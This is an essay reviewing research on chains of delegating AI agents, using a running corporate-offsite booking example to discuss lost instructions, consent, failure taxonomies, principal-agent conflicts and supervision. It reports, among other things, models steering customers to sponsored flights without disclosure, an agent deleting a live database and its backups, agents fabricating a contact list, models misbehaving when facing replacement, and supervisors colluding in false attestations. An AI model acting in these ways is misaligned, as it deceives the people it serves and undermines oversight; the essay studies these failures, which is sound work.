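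Saracay and colleagues then had five models advise simulated shoppers who formed preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start, but shoppers ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time when it had to draw out their preferences in a conversation of at most five turns. No model exceeded 56% in these conversations in any of the three product areas. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 spent a fifth of its questions asking shoppers to confirm what they had already told it.

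What does it cost to take a request literally? Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, measured it for travel. Someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may happily accept a 3.3 if meals average under $30, but a literal-minded planner never considers those restaurants. In 88 travel tasks, they gave each simulated traveller one trade-off of this kind that the request didn't mention. They then tried several versions of the request on the same planning program:

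- With the original request, it produced a plan that the traveller would accept in 12% of cases.
- With the trade-off added, it did so in 55%.
- With all the preferences deleted, it did so in 8%, so a free hand was no better than literal obedience.
- With requests revised by 14 agent systems, which could each put ten questions or sample plans to the traveller, it did so in 47% at best.

The agents mostly asked about preferences. When Zhang and colleagues had the same models show plans instead, within the same limit of ten, the match between the revised request and the acceptable plans improved by 9.7 points out of 100 with one model and 11.2 with another. They also compared the simulated travellers' judgments with those of 20 people, who agreed with the simulation about as often as they agreed with one another.

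Human travel agents seem to have learned this too, since they bring out old itineraries early. But both experiments with simulated people fix each person's preferences before the conversation starts and measure how many of them it reveals. Neither includes someone whose idea of the trip changes as she looks at hotels, or who has to decide for the first time which of two aims matters more. There is little evidence so far about conflicts of that sort.

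### Splitting the task until every part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues address vague requests with a rule called contract-first decomposition. The agent keeps splitting any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to check, until every piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

Most of Ana's request is specific enough for anyone to check three days, Lisbon, May and €30,000 against an itinerary and an invoice. "Somewhere people will like" is too vague to check, so A has to split it into narrower requirements, perhaps a guest rating of at least 4.5, a location within a kilometre of the old town, a terrace and a good breakfast. If "good" is too subjective, A can replace it with a minimum number of hot dishes.

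Every piece is now easy to check, but a hotel could have all of them and still bore these 40 people, and they might love one without a terrace. Splitting the goal further only produces more items of the same kind. In software, where the rule fits best, parts that pass their tests and fit together usually make a working program. A list of amenities is a less reliable guide to whether people will like a hotel, and nobody can check in February how 40 people will feel in May.

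The list also changes what the agents work towards. A chose the rating and the terrace as evidence that people would like the place. Once these criteria are in the contract, C's fee and reputation depend on them, and C gains nothing by looking for a hotel with some charm. If C finds a plain hotel with a terrace and a lovely one without, it has reason to choose the plain one. The original aim is then lost even though every agent has kept to its contract.

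Tomašev and colleagues want a person, the "Human-as-Value-Specifier", to set the standard for highly subjective tasks, and they want the agent to mark some pieces of a task for people to do. This is in some tension with their rule that the agent should go on splitting whatever is subjective. A reasonable way to combine the two is to stop splitting once the pieces no longer add up to the whole, and to leave that part to a person's judgment. A could then show three hotels that pass all the other checks and let someone pick. Ana asked for a place that people would like, and a few of her employees are probably better judges of that than she is, so she need not be the one who picks.

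### Which gaps should go back to the person

An agent can't return every gap, if only because too many questions wear people out. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, adds that irrelevant or unusable answers can cancel out the benefit of asking more. A rough rule, which none of these works proposes in this form, is to compare the cost of a question with the loss that it is likely to prevent. The agent should ask when

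$$a\,p\,\min(L, R) > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent's own guess would be wrong in a way that Ana minds, and $a$ is the chance that her answer would correct it. $L$ is the loss if the mistake stands, $R$ is the cost of undoing it, and $c$ is the cost of asking, in time and delay. The stakes determine $L$, and reversibility determines $R$, which is unlimited for an act that nobody can undo. Subjectivity raises $p$, because the agent has less to base its guess on, but it can also lower $a$, because Ana may have no answer until she sees some options. Showing her two or three takes longer than asking a question but is much more likely to get a useful answer.

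If one person in 50 needs step-free access, there is a 55% chance that at least one of Ana's 40 employees does. If one hotel in four lacks it, there is about a 14% chance that an unchecked hotel will be unsuitable for at least one employee. The €8,000 deposit is non-refundable, so the expected loss is around €1,100, not counting the effect on an employee of being left out. Emailing the staff to ask about access needs takes a few minutes. Both shares are invented, but the email would be worth sending even if the expected loss were a tenth as large.

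When a hotel offers free cancellation, $R$ is close to zero, so the agent can book a room and then show Ana the reservation. It could handle many gaps this way, as long as the booking can be cancelled.

The rule doesn't help when the agent hasn't noticed a gap, because it then has no reason to estimate $p$. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a person, but that still relies on the agent to see the ambiguity. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gives evidence that high stakes alone don't make agents more careful. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system at a company called PocketOS, deleted the live database and its backups. It seems safer to have the agent go through a standard list of questions before any irreversible payment or deletion, whether or not it sees a problem.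 The list would include the questions that a professional in the field would ask, such as those about access for an event.

The rule is also weak because it counts only losses. If A is 95% sure that Ana wants a reward for her staff rather than a strategy meeting, the formula may well favor going ahead without asking. But the purpose of the offsite is the part of the goal that she is most likely to see as hers to decide, and it may remain unsettled until she does. A should raise it even when its guess would probably please her. If she replies that she doesn't mind and A can choose, she has knowingly left the choice to A, which is enough for authorship.

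A can ask Ana such a question directly, but D, which is about to pay the deposit, would have to send it back through C and B.

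## How an instruction changes as it passes from agent to agent

Suppose the question about access does get back to Ana. She answers that a colleague uses a wheelchair, so the hotel must have step-free access from the street to every room the group will use. A tells B to find "an accessible hotel". B advertises for "good accessibility", C tells D that the client wants a lift, and D pays the deposit to a hotel that has two lifts but also has six steps up to the front door. No agent lied, and each message is a passable summary of the one before it.

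Fidelity, the second condition, requires that the agents' actions depend on Ana's reasons. Ana stated her reason outright, but it was still lost as her instruction passed from agent to agent. This can happen even if every agent is honest. Agents whose owners earn more from a different hotel cause further problems.

### Small losses multiply

Suppose that each hand-over preserves the meaning of an instruction with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and that an instruction stays distorted once an agent has distorted it. The chance of loss after $k$ hand-overs is then

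$$L(k) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the loss is 14.1% after five hand-overs and 26.3% after ten. Ana's request goes through four hand-overs before D acts, so the loss is 11.5%. D's report returns through the same four hand-overs, and if it is just as likely to change at each one, there is a 21.6% chance that either the instruction or the report is wrong when it arrives. The 3% is only an illustration, since the experiments described below record what goes wrong but don't measure a rate per hand-over.

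The economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction $\alpha$ of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a firm with $n$ levels, the control that remains at the bottom is $\alpha^{n-1}$ and the control loss is $1-\alpha^{n-1}$. This is the formula above, with $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$ and $n-1$ hand-overs. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the next manager intact and 95% of those are passed intact to the worker, so the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions intact.

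Williamson's $\alpha$ measures how much of the content survives, while $1-\varepsilon$ is the chance that one particular requirement survives. The two are nearly equivalent for a firm that issues thousands of instructions, but the difference matters to Ana because losing the access requirement would spoil the offsite even if everything else arrived intact.

Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. One drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it, each from the previous copy. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet participants often believed they had passed on everything important. Language models copy names and numbers much more reliably than people repeat them from memory, so their losses probably come mostly from summarising and rewording. Williamson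 stressed that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superior's goals.

He also counted the losses on the way up, because a longer hierarchy gives the person at the top worse information. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a firm in which the quality of communication varies over time. They concluded that the head of every hierarchy eventually lacks the information to diagnose what has gone wrong. That may take a very long time, and a simulation can only make the claim plausible. Still, Ana relies mainly on the chain that distorts her instruction for evidence that something is wrong.

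Many short chains can be as risky as one long one. Ana's 40 employees each need a travel booking. If each booking goes through three hand-overs, it has a 91.3% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of the 40 is wrong is about 97%. On average, three or four people would get something other than what they needed. That's tolerable if the errors are about seat preferences, but not if they affect a passenger who has to travel with medical equipment.

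Checking helps a great deal with the long chain. If each agent catches 80% of its own errors before it passes the work on, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.006 and the ten-step loss to about 5.8%. But there is still a 51% chance that at least one of the 40 bookings goes wrong.

### Shared errors, lucky errors and second looks

The formula assumes that errors at different hand-overs are independent, but agents built on the same model may all misread the same phrase. Shared errors make deviations rarer but much larger. In the extreme case, either every agent misreads "accessible" or none does, so a chain of ten is no more likely to fail than a single hand-over. There would then be a 97% chance that all 40 bookings are right and a 3% chance that all are wrong.

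They also make checking less effective, because the 80% catch rate depends on the checker seeing what the writer missed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If shared blind spots cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the ten-step loss rises from 5.8% to 16.6%.

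Errors can also cancel out, at least in quantities. If each of ten agents changes a budget by about 3%, up or down at random, the final figure is typically off by less than 10%, but if they all cut it by 3%, it ends up 26% too low. Once an agent drops a requirement from the message, later agents rarely restore it by chance, although D might check for steps on every booking out of habit.

Researchers disagree about whether a later step can correct an earlier one's errors. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that, with effective monitoring, firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the version it was copied from. This is right if each agent sees only the previous agent's message, but an agent that can read Ana's own words has a better source.

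Suppose that an agent that receives a distorted instruction restores it with probability $r$. The loss then levels off at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $r = 0.2$, the loss is 12.1% after ten hand-overs and never rises above about 13%. Without restoration, it would be 78% after fifty. Over ten hand-overs, catching 80% of errors as they occur works better than restoring one in five distorted instructions at each hand-over. Over fifty, it works worse, because uncaught errors accumulate and raise the loss to 26%. Restoring an instruction does not recover a deposit that D has already paid.

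The formula also leaves out what agents add. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while the agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Going back to a shared record did not help these agents, because one of them had written it. To restore an instruction, an agent must be able to distinguish the person's words from what other agents have produced.

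### Requests that nobody questions

An agent will look at the original request only if something prompts it to. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. Every organisation needs this range, because an employee who debated every order would be of little use. The economist Herbert Simon defined authority in similar terms, as a worker's willingness to let the boss choose the task within an "area of acceptance".

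Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, whose zone includes any request that their safety training and standing instructions don't clearly rule out. "Find a hotel with a lift" is well within the zone. The instruction is harmful only if someone in the group uses a wheelchair and can't climb the steps, and D doesn't know that. Any agent in the chain might refuse a plainly dangerous request, but all of them will pass on an ordinary-looking one that no longer serves its original purpose.

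A large difference in standing or ability, which Tomašev and colleagues call an authority gradient, can make this worse. A capable orchestrator may write too short a brief because it overestimates what its sub-agent knows. The sub-agent may not object, because it has learned to follow instructions and to please.

One proposed remedy, called "dynamic cognitive friction", is for agents to question ambiguous requests. The paper that proposes it doesn't test it, and it could often interrupt work needlessly. If each of ten agents in a chain queries 5% of clear instructions, about 40% of chains will be interrupted at least once.

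Friction also depends on what the message contains. D sees nothing ambiguous in a request for a lift, but if the message read "a lift, because one guest uses a wheelchair", D would have a reason to ask about the front door. Passing on the reason with the instruction is an easy way to make later agents more alert, and it is close to what tracking requires.

### Consent that loses its meaning

A chain of delegation can also end in an action the person never agreed to, even when every agent interprets its instructions reasonably. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives the example of a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which gets a third to dispose of expired food. Most people wouldn't think they had agreed to have their belongings thrown away.

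Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation, and gives four reasons for it. Some acts are irreversible. Consent gets old, and the person may have changed their mind. Later agents don't see the conditions that came with it. And vague permission allows a slightly different interpretation at every step. He combines these into a risk score:

$$\Gamma = w_1 I + w_2 T + w_3 D + w_4 A$$

$I$ measures how irreversible the act is, $T$ the time since consent, $D$ the position in the chain and $A$ the ambiguity of the original permission. All four run from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. When $\Gamma$ exceeds a threshold, the system has to ask the person again.

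In Haklidir's worked example, a patient has consented to "daily care assistance". Three hours later, a bedside robot, the third in the chain, is about to give her oral medication. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, $\Gamma$ is 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask. If the first robot had given the medication itself, $D$ would have been 0.2 and $\Gamma$ 0.415, and the score alone would not have required it to ask.

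Nobody has tested whether such a score matches what people think they agreed to. Haklidir calls the notation "conceptual scaffolding" and leaves user studies and the choice of weights to future work. He also warns that people who get too many requests for consent start to approve them automatically.

Two parts of the proposal don't need the score. One is a record of the person's consent that forbids further delegation unless she has explicitly allowed it. The other is a rule that an irreversible act always requires new consent. Haklidir limits his argument to robots because physical acts often can't be undone, but paying a non-refundable deposit is also irreversible. Under these rules, A would have had to ask Ana whether other agents could spend her money, and D would have needed her approval before paying. Enforcing such limits in software is a separate problem.

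### What goes wrong in experiments

The best-known catalogue of failures in groups of language-model agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 1,642 records of runs on seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the shares under MAST's three headings:

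| Source of failure | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Missing or faulty checks | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

The shares are percentages of all failures, not of all runs. The examples in the first two rows are the closest to a lost instruction and together make up about a quarter of all failures. A specification failure is not always the fault of whoever wrote the request, since the agents in the first row ignored explicit instructions.

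Agents have improved a lot since then. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with current models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks included legal work, customer records, software releases and purchasing. Each agent worked for a separate principal and had files that the others couldn't see, much like B and C. When agents delegated part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements.

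Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Sometimes a fact came up in conversation but appeared in neither agent's filed record. Errors also reached reports to the principal. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert report as "not provided" although another agent had it and the lead had never asked. Some agents did push back, for instance by pointing out that the documents were probably on the other agent's machine, but others in the same position guessed. The study shows that these failures occur but does not measure how often, and some of its scenarios gave the agents opposed interests. Even so, it suggests that better models have not made agents check one another unprompted.

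In pipelines, where each agent works on the previous one's output, mistakes at the start do the most damage. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In the model, $r$ seems to be low when nothing in the set-up forces agents to check earlier work.

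Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that debate a question over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields, and 3,543 of 7,300 attempts (49%) ended in a wrong answer. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally frequent in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The difference came later, when the group stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones.

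Some of that contrast follows by definition, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has not recovered. The agents also ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and debated a shared question instead of passing work down a chain. The similar rates of faulty reasoning are more informative, and suggest that lowering $\varepsilon$ may matter less than giving agents a good chance to notice and repair a mistake.

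### Which remedies help most

The next table applies the simple model to three remedies, again with a 3% loss per hand-over and independent errors. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 40 three-step bookings goes wrong.

| Remedy | Loss after 5 steps | Loss after 10 steps | At least one of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 26.3% | 97% |
| Each step catches 80% of its errors | 3.0% | 5.8% | 51% |
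| A final check catches 80% of all errors | 2.8% | 5.3% | 51% |
| The last agent works from the original request | 3.0% | 3.0% | 70% |

Passing on the original request works best in a long chain, because the last agent reads it directly and it can be misread only once, however long the chain is. Pitre and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. When agents could retrieve source documents, the failure rate on questions that combined several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. But Ana's original message doesn't include later decisions, such as how much of the budget A set aside for the venue, so D needs both her words and C's instructions, and has to ask about any conflict between them.

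Shortening the chain from ten steps to five cuts the loss from 26.3% to 14.1%. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider first whether a fixed sequence of steps would do the job without autonomous agents. However, a flatter hierarchy gives each superior more subordinates to instruct. To direct 100 workers, a firm needs three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. If managers with ten subordinates lose 5% at each hand-over, the taller firm does better only if having smaller teams reduces the loss at each hand-over to below about 3.4%. An orchestrator can probably write ten careful briefs more easily than a busy manager can, which favours flat arrangements of agents. But language models also lose track of their task when given too much text.

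Forms can make each step more reliable. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a plain sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had had to fill in a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have stopped the booking. A form would have helped Ana's colleague only if it had a field for step-free access. A field marked "accessible: yes" would have lost the same detail as A's message.

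In the table, a final check does slightly better than equally good checks at every step. But it is hard to make one check that good, and by then the deposit may already have been paid. A sensible compromise is to check the complete plan just before the first irreversible payment. This check should compare the plan with everything Ana asked for, because parts that are each correct may still not fit together. For example, the flights might land at eleven when the hotel's reception closes at ten, even though neither booking contains an error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

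These remedies need to be part of the software. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw verification only where the procedure enforced it, for instance through an automatic comparison of two results. They also saw a problem with passing on the original request, because buyers' agents routinely revealed their principals' private spending rules to sellers. If B forwards Ana's message to C, the broker learns that she would pay up to €30,000 and that one of her employees uses a wheelchair. B could instead leave out the budget and say only that a guest needs a level route from the street to every room.

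## Sub-agents that serve other interests

Suppose C, the outside broker, finds two Lisbon hotels that meet every term of its contract with B, including the level route from the street. One is on a quiet square and pays C's owner an 8% commission. The other overlooks a car park and pays 15%. C recommends the second hotel, which earns C's owner €840 more on a €12,000 booking.

C's message to B contains no mistake, but fidelity still fails because C chose the hotel based on commission. Passing Ana's own words down the chain might not have changed the recommendation, and the finished plan would probably pass a check because the hotel has everything on the list.

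### What the orchestrator can't see

Economists separate two gaps in a principal's knowledge. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal sees the result of the work but not what the agent did to get it. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply both ideas to an orchestrator and its sub-agents, using hidden information for what an agent knows about itself before it gets the job. B didn't know about the commissions when it chose C, which is hidden information. B also can't tell whether C compared forty hotels or only the two that pay best, which is hidden action.

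Between people, these gaps persist mostly because watching takes time. Rauba and colleagues point out three further causes in software. First, a sub-agent works within a context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and what it reads there stays private unless the sub-agent shares it. C may read forty hotel pages and send B one paragraph. Second, the model's tendencies are stored in its numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a list of aims. Third, an agent's explanation of a decision is usually composed afterwards, and the reasoning that led to the decision stays hidden. B could demand C's full log, but C's owner might refuse, and even if the owner agreed, B would have to read the forty pages that it hired C to read.

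None of this does any harm if the agent's aims match the principal's. Rauba and his co-authors argue that language models can acquire aims of their own, and cite simulated tests in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement. It is unclear how far those results apply to tasks such as booking a hotel. But a much milder preference could matter. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Someone who saw only whether the transfer went through would not know how hard the agent had tried.

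### Shadow principals

Companies' aims are a more ordinary source of conflict. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) calls the developers that design, build and market an agent its "shadow principals". They have a persistent and largely invisible influence over what the agent does while it supposedly acts for the user. She thinks agency law can't currently deal with them adequately, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

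*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) lists more parties who can steer an agent: the company that trains the model, the one that runs it, the developer who builds the application around it, and the providers of its tools. The user can't observe or change most of what these parties do, and has no contract with most of them. A human broker may also take money from the other side, but nobody else can alter the broker's reasoning the way some of these parties can alter an agent's.

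Conflicts of interest can also arise without a commission. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers a developer that profits from keeping users engaged and also controls how its assistant behaves. The paper argues that the developer breaches its duty of loyalty if it puts its interest in engagement first, even if no user comes to harm. Correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision. This standard is demanding, but it suits cases where harm is hard to detect, such as Ana's, since she may never learn about the hotel on the square.

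Tool providers can influence a chain of agents in their own interest without changing the model. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such calls, and the tool's reply goes into the text that the model reads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) queried public MCP servers and found evidence of paid advertisements on 579 of 101,363, or 0.57%. A chain that called 50 of these servers at random would have about a 25% chance of reaching at least one with advertising. Real agents don't choose servers at random, and the count excludes servers that require a login.

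Among 6,499 advertisements, only 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many tools returned different advertisements when a request showed an intention to buy, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard marking for every paid item, which the user's software would display whatever the model wrote. That would work well if Ana's own assistant called the tool. If D calls it, C and B both have to pass the marking on before it can reach Ana's screen.

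### Caught between a user and a company

Early experiments on divided loyalty used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps describes a 2023 study with Rebecca Ranson in which a chatbot represented the oil company Shell while helping an environmentally minded customer buy a car. When only Shell would see its reasons, the chatbot chose a petrol Porsche over the electric car the customer preferred. It was more likely to choose the electric car when the customer would see its reasons. Those models are long out of date, but the set-up is still in use.

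Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the assistant had two flights to choose from, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

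In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the customer's choice, but nearly every time it failed to disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any of the replies, so a check on facts alone would have passed all of them.

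The models were going along with the booking site's request to varying degrees, as a shop assistant might, rather than pursuing secret aims. This is a problem because customers may believe the assistant is working for them. The behavior is also hard to correct from outside. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both recommended the sponsored flight more often in most conditions.

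*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored. People who used a language-model interface picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering. Liu's own test is closer to Ana's case but provides much weaker evidence. One small model wrote travel offers designed either to earn commissions or to state plain facts, and another played the traveller. In 143 borderline cases, the offers designed to earn commissions raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points.

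A surprisingly simple defence is to ask the model for a neutral comparison table before it makes a recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models, some released in 2026, and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the user asked for the table first, that fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. B could easily send every broker the same request. But in the experiment the model had already been shown the cheap flight, whereas C decides which hotels enter the table.

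Sub-agents may also favour whoever they report to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much of a company's research or marketing budget to cut. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. Some models reported to the chief executive and others to the board or an outside auditor, and all were told to be objective. When the company was about to miss the target, models under the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget, compared with a further 4.3% for those under the auditor. This 3.8-point gap could be chance (p = 0.065), and comparing the chief executive with the auditor and board combined gives only a slightly larger and clearer gap (4.2 points, p = 0.027). Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and most of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

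A follow-up with four models is more persuasive. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. If this holds in delegation chains, D will slightly favour C, and C will slightly favour B, but only A reports to Ana.

### What a profit-seeking intermediary costs

A small calculation shows what a principal loses when an intermediary negotiates for its own benefit, which none of these experiments does. In it, a buyer values a service at 1. The supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the supplier knows it.

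1. If the buyer deals directly and offers a price $x$, the supplier accepts whenever its cost is below $x$, which has probability $x$. The buyer expects $x(1-x)$. The best offer is 0.5, which brings 0.25.
2. Now the buyer has to go through a broker and sees only the total price $p$. The broker offers the supplier $y$, keeps the difference and expects $y(p-y)$, so it offers $y = p/2$. The supplier accepts with probability $p/2$, and the buyer expects $\frac{p}{2}(1-p)$. The best price is still 0.5, but it now brings only 0.125.
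3. Every further broker also passes on half of what it gets. With $n$ brokers in a row, the buyer expects $0.25/2^n$.

The broker expects to earn 0.0625, half of what the buyer loses, because the high mark-up stops half of the deals that the buyer would have made directly.

Suppose the buyer can see what the broker pays the supplier. The buyer promises to reimburse that price, up to 0.5, and to add a fee of 0.01 for each completed deal. The broker no longer gains from a low offer, so it offers the full 0.5, and the buyer's expected payoff is 0.245. Without the ceiling, the broker would offer the supplier 1 to make sure of its fee.

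| Arrangement | Supplier ends up with | Chance of a deal | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| One broker, hidden sub-contract | 0.25 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Two brokers, hidden sub-contracts | 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.0625 |
| One broker, visible price, fee of 0.01 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.245 |
| The same, with a secret kickback | 0.255 | 25.5% | 0.125 |
| One broker that pays 0.25 in advance | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

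The last row shows how the buyer can delegate contracting without losing anything. The buyer promises the broker the full value of 1 for a completed deal, but charges it 0.25 beforehand, whether or not a supplier accepts. The broker then bargains exactly as the buyer would have done and breaks even on average. However, the broker must be able to afford losing the 0.25 when no supplier accepts, which happens half the time. Delegation otherwise hurts the buyer because the buyer and the broker each have to guess at the supplier's cost, so the buyer's loss also disappears if the broker knows that cost. The buyer can then offer 0.5, and the broker completes every deal that costs less than that.

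Seeing the price helps only if the supplier keeps the full amount. A broker could put 0.5 on the invoice and require the supplier to secretly pay some of it back. The most profitable kickback is 0.245, which leaves the supplier with 0.255 and returns the buyer almost exactly to the 0.125 of the hidden sub-contract. A smart contract that records what C pays D can't record a payment between their owners' bank accounts.

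The hotel's commission to C's owner works much like such a kickback. B could ask C to declare its commissions, and could offer to pay a flat fee in their place, though C's owner would want the fee to make up for the €840. The calculation assumes that the buyer could have found the supplier alone, so it doesn't show that Ana should avoid brokers. If the buyer would find a supplier less than half the time without help, even the broker with a hidden mark-up is worth using.

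### When B vouches for C

A cannot easily check whether C did its work properly, because it has no access to C's systems and little attention to spare. One answer is attestation, in which B monitors C and sends A a signed statement about C's work. C monitors D and reports to B in the same way, so A has to read only one report, however long the chain is.

A digital signature proves that B made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. B may sign that "the venue passed its access check" because C signed that D had checked, and perhaps no agent in the chain looked at the entrance. B also has a reason to be lenient towards C, because B chose C and a bad report on C makes B look bad too.

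Worse, the supervisor and the supervised can share the gains from a false report. Say that C saves €300 by skipping the access check. It can offer B's side anything up to €300 to sign anyway. For an honest report to be worth more to B than the largest bribe, A needs

$$R + qP \ge G$$

where $G$ is what C gains from the false report, $R$ is B's reward for exposing a fault, $q$ is the chance that a later inspection uncovers a false report and $P$ is the penalty. With no reward and one inspection in ten, the penalty has to be at least €3,000. With no inspections, the reward has to be €300, and A should pay it only for faults that B can document, because otherwise B will start inventing them. Honest supervision thus has a price even when nobody cheats, and the price rises with the amount at stake.

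An AI agent may favour its own developer's models even without a bribe. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, and the agents mostly didn't disclose that the labels had influenced them. The biases were often small, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so the results don't justify ranking companies. They do suggest that one agent's attestation about another is more reliable if the first doesn't know who made the second.

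*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) also models the supervisor's own motives. A designer can't see how hard a team of AI agents works, so it hires a supervisory agent. The supervisor measures the team's performance more accurately when it puts in more effort, but it needs an incentive to do so. Ray proves that when circumstances such as uncertainty change, the designer should change the size of the team and leave each agent's incentives as they are. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers rather than the weakest, because skill at one level makes skill at the other more valuable.

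These results depend on agents responding to rewards. Ray acknowledges that the focus on money may not suit agents influenced by other factors, and suggests that others test the findings in practice.

### Can anyone pay software to be loyal?

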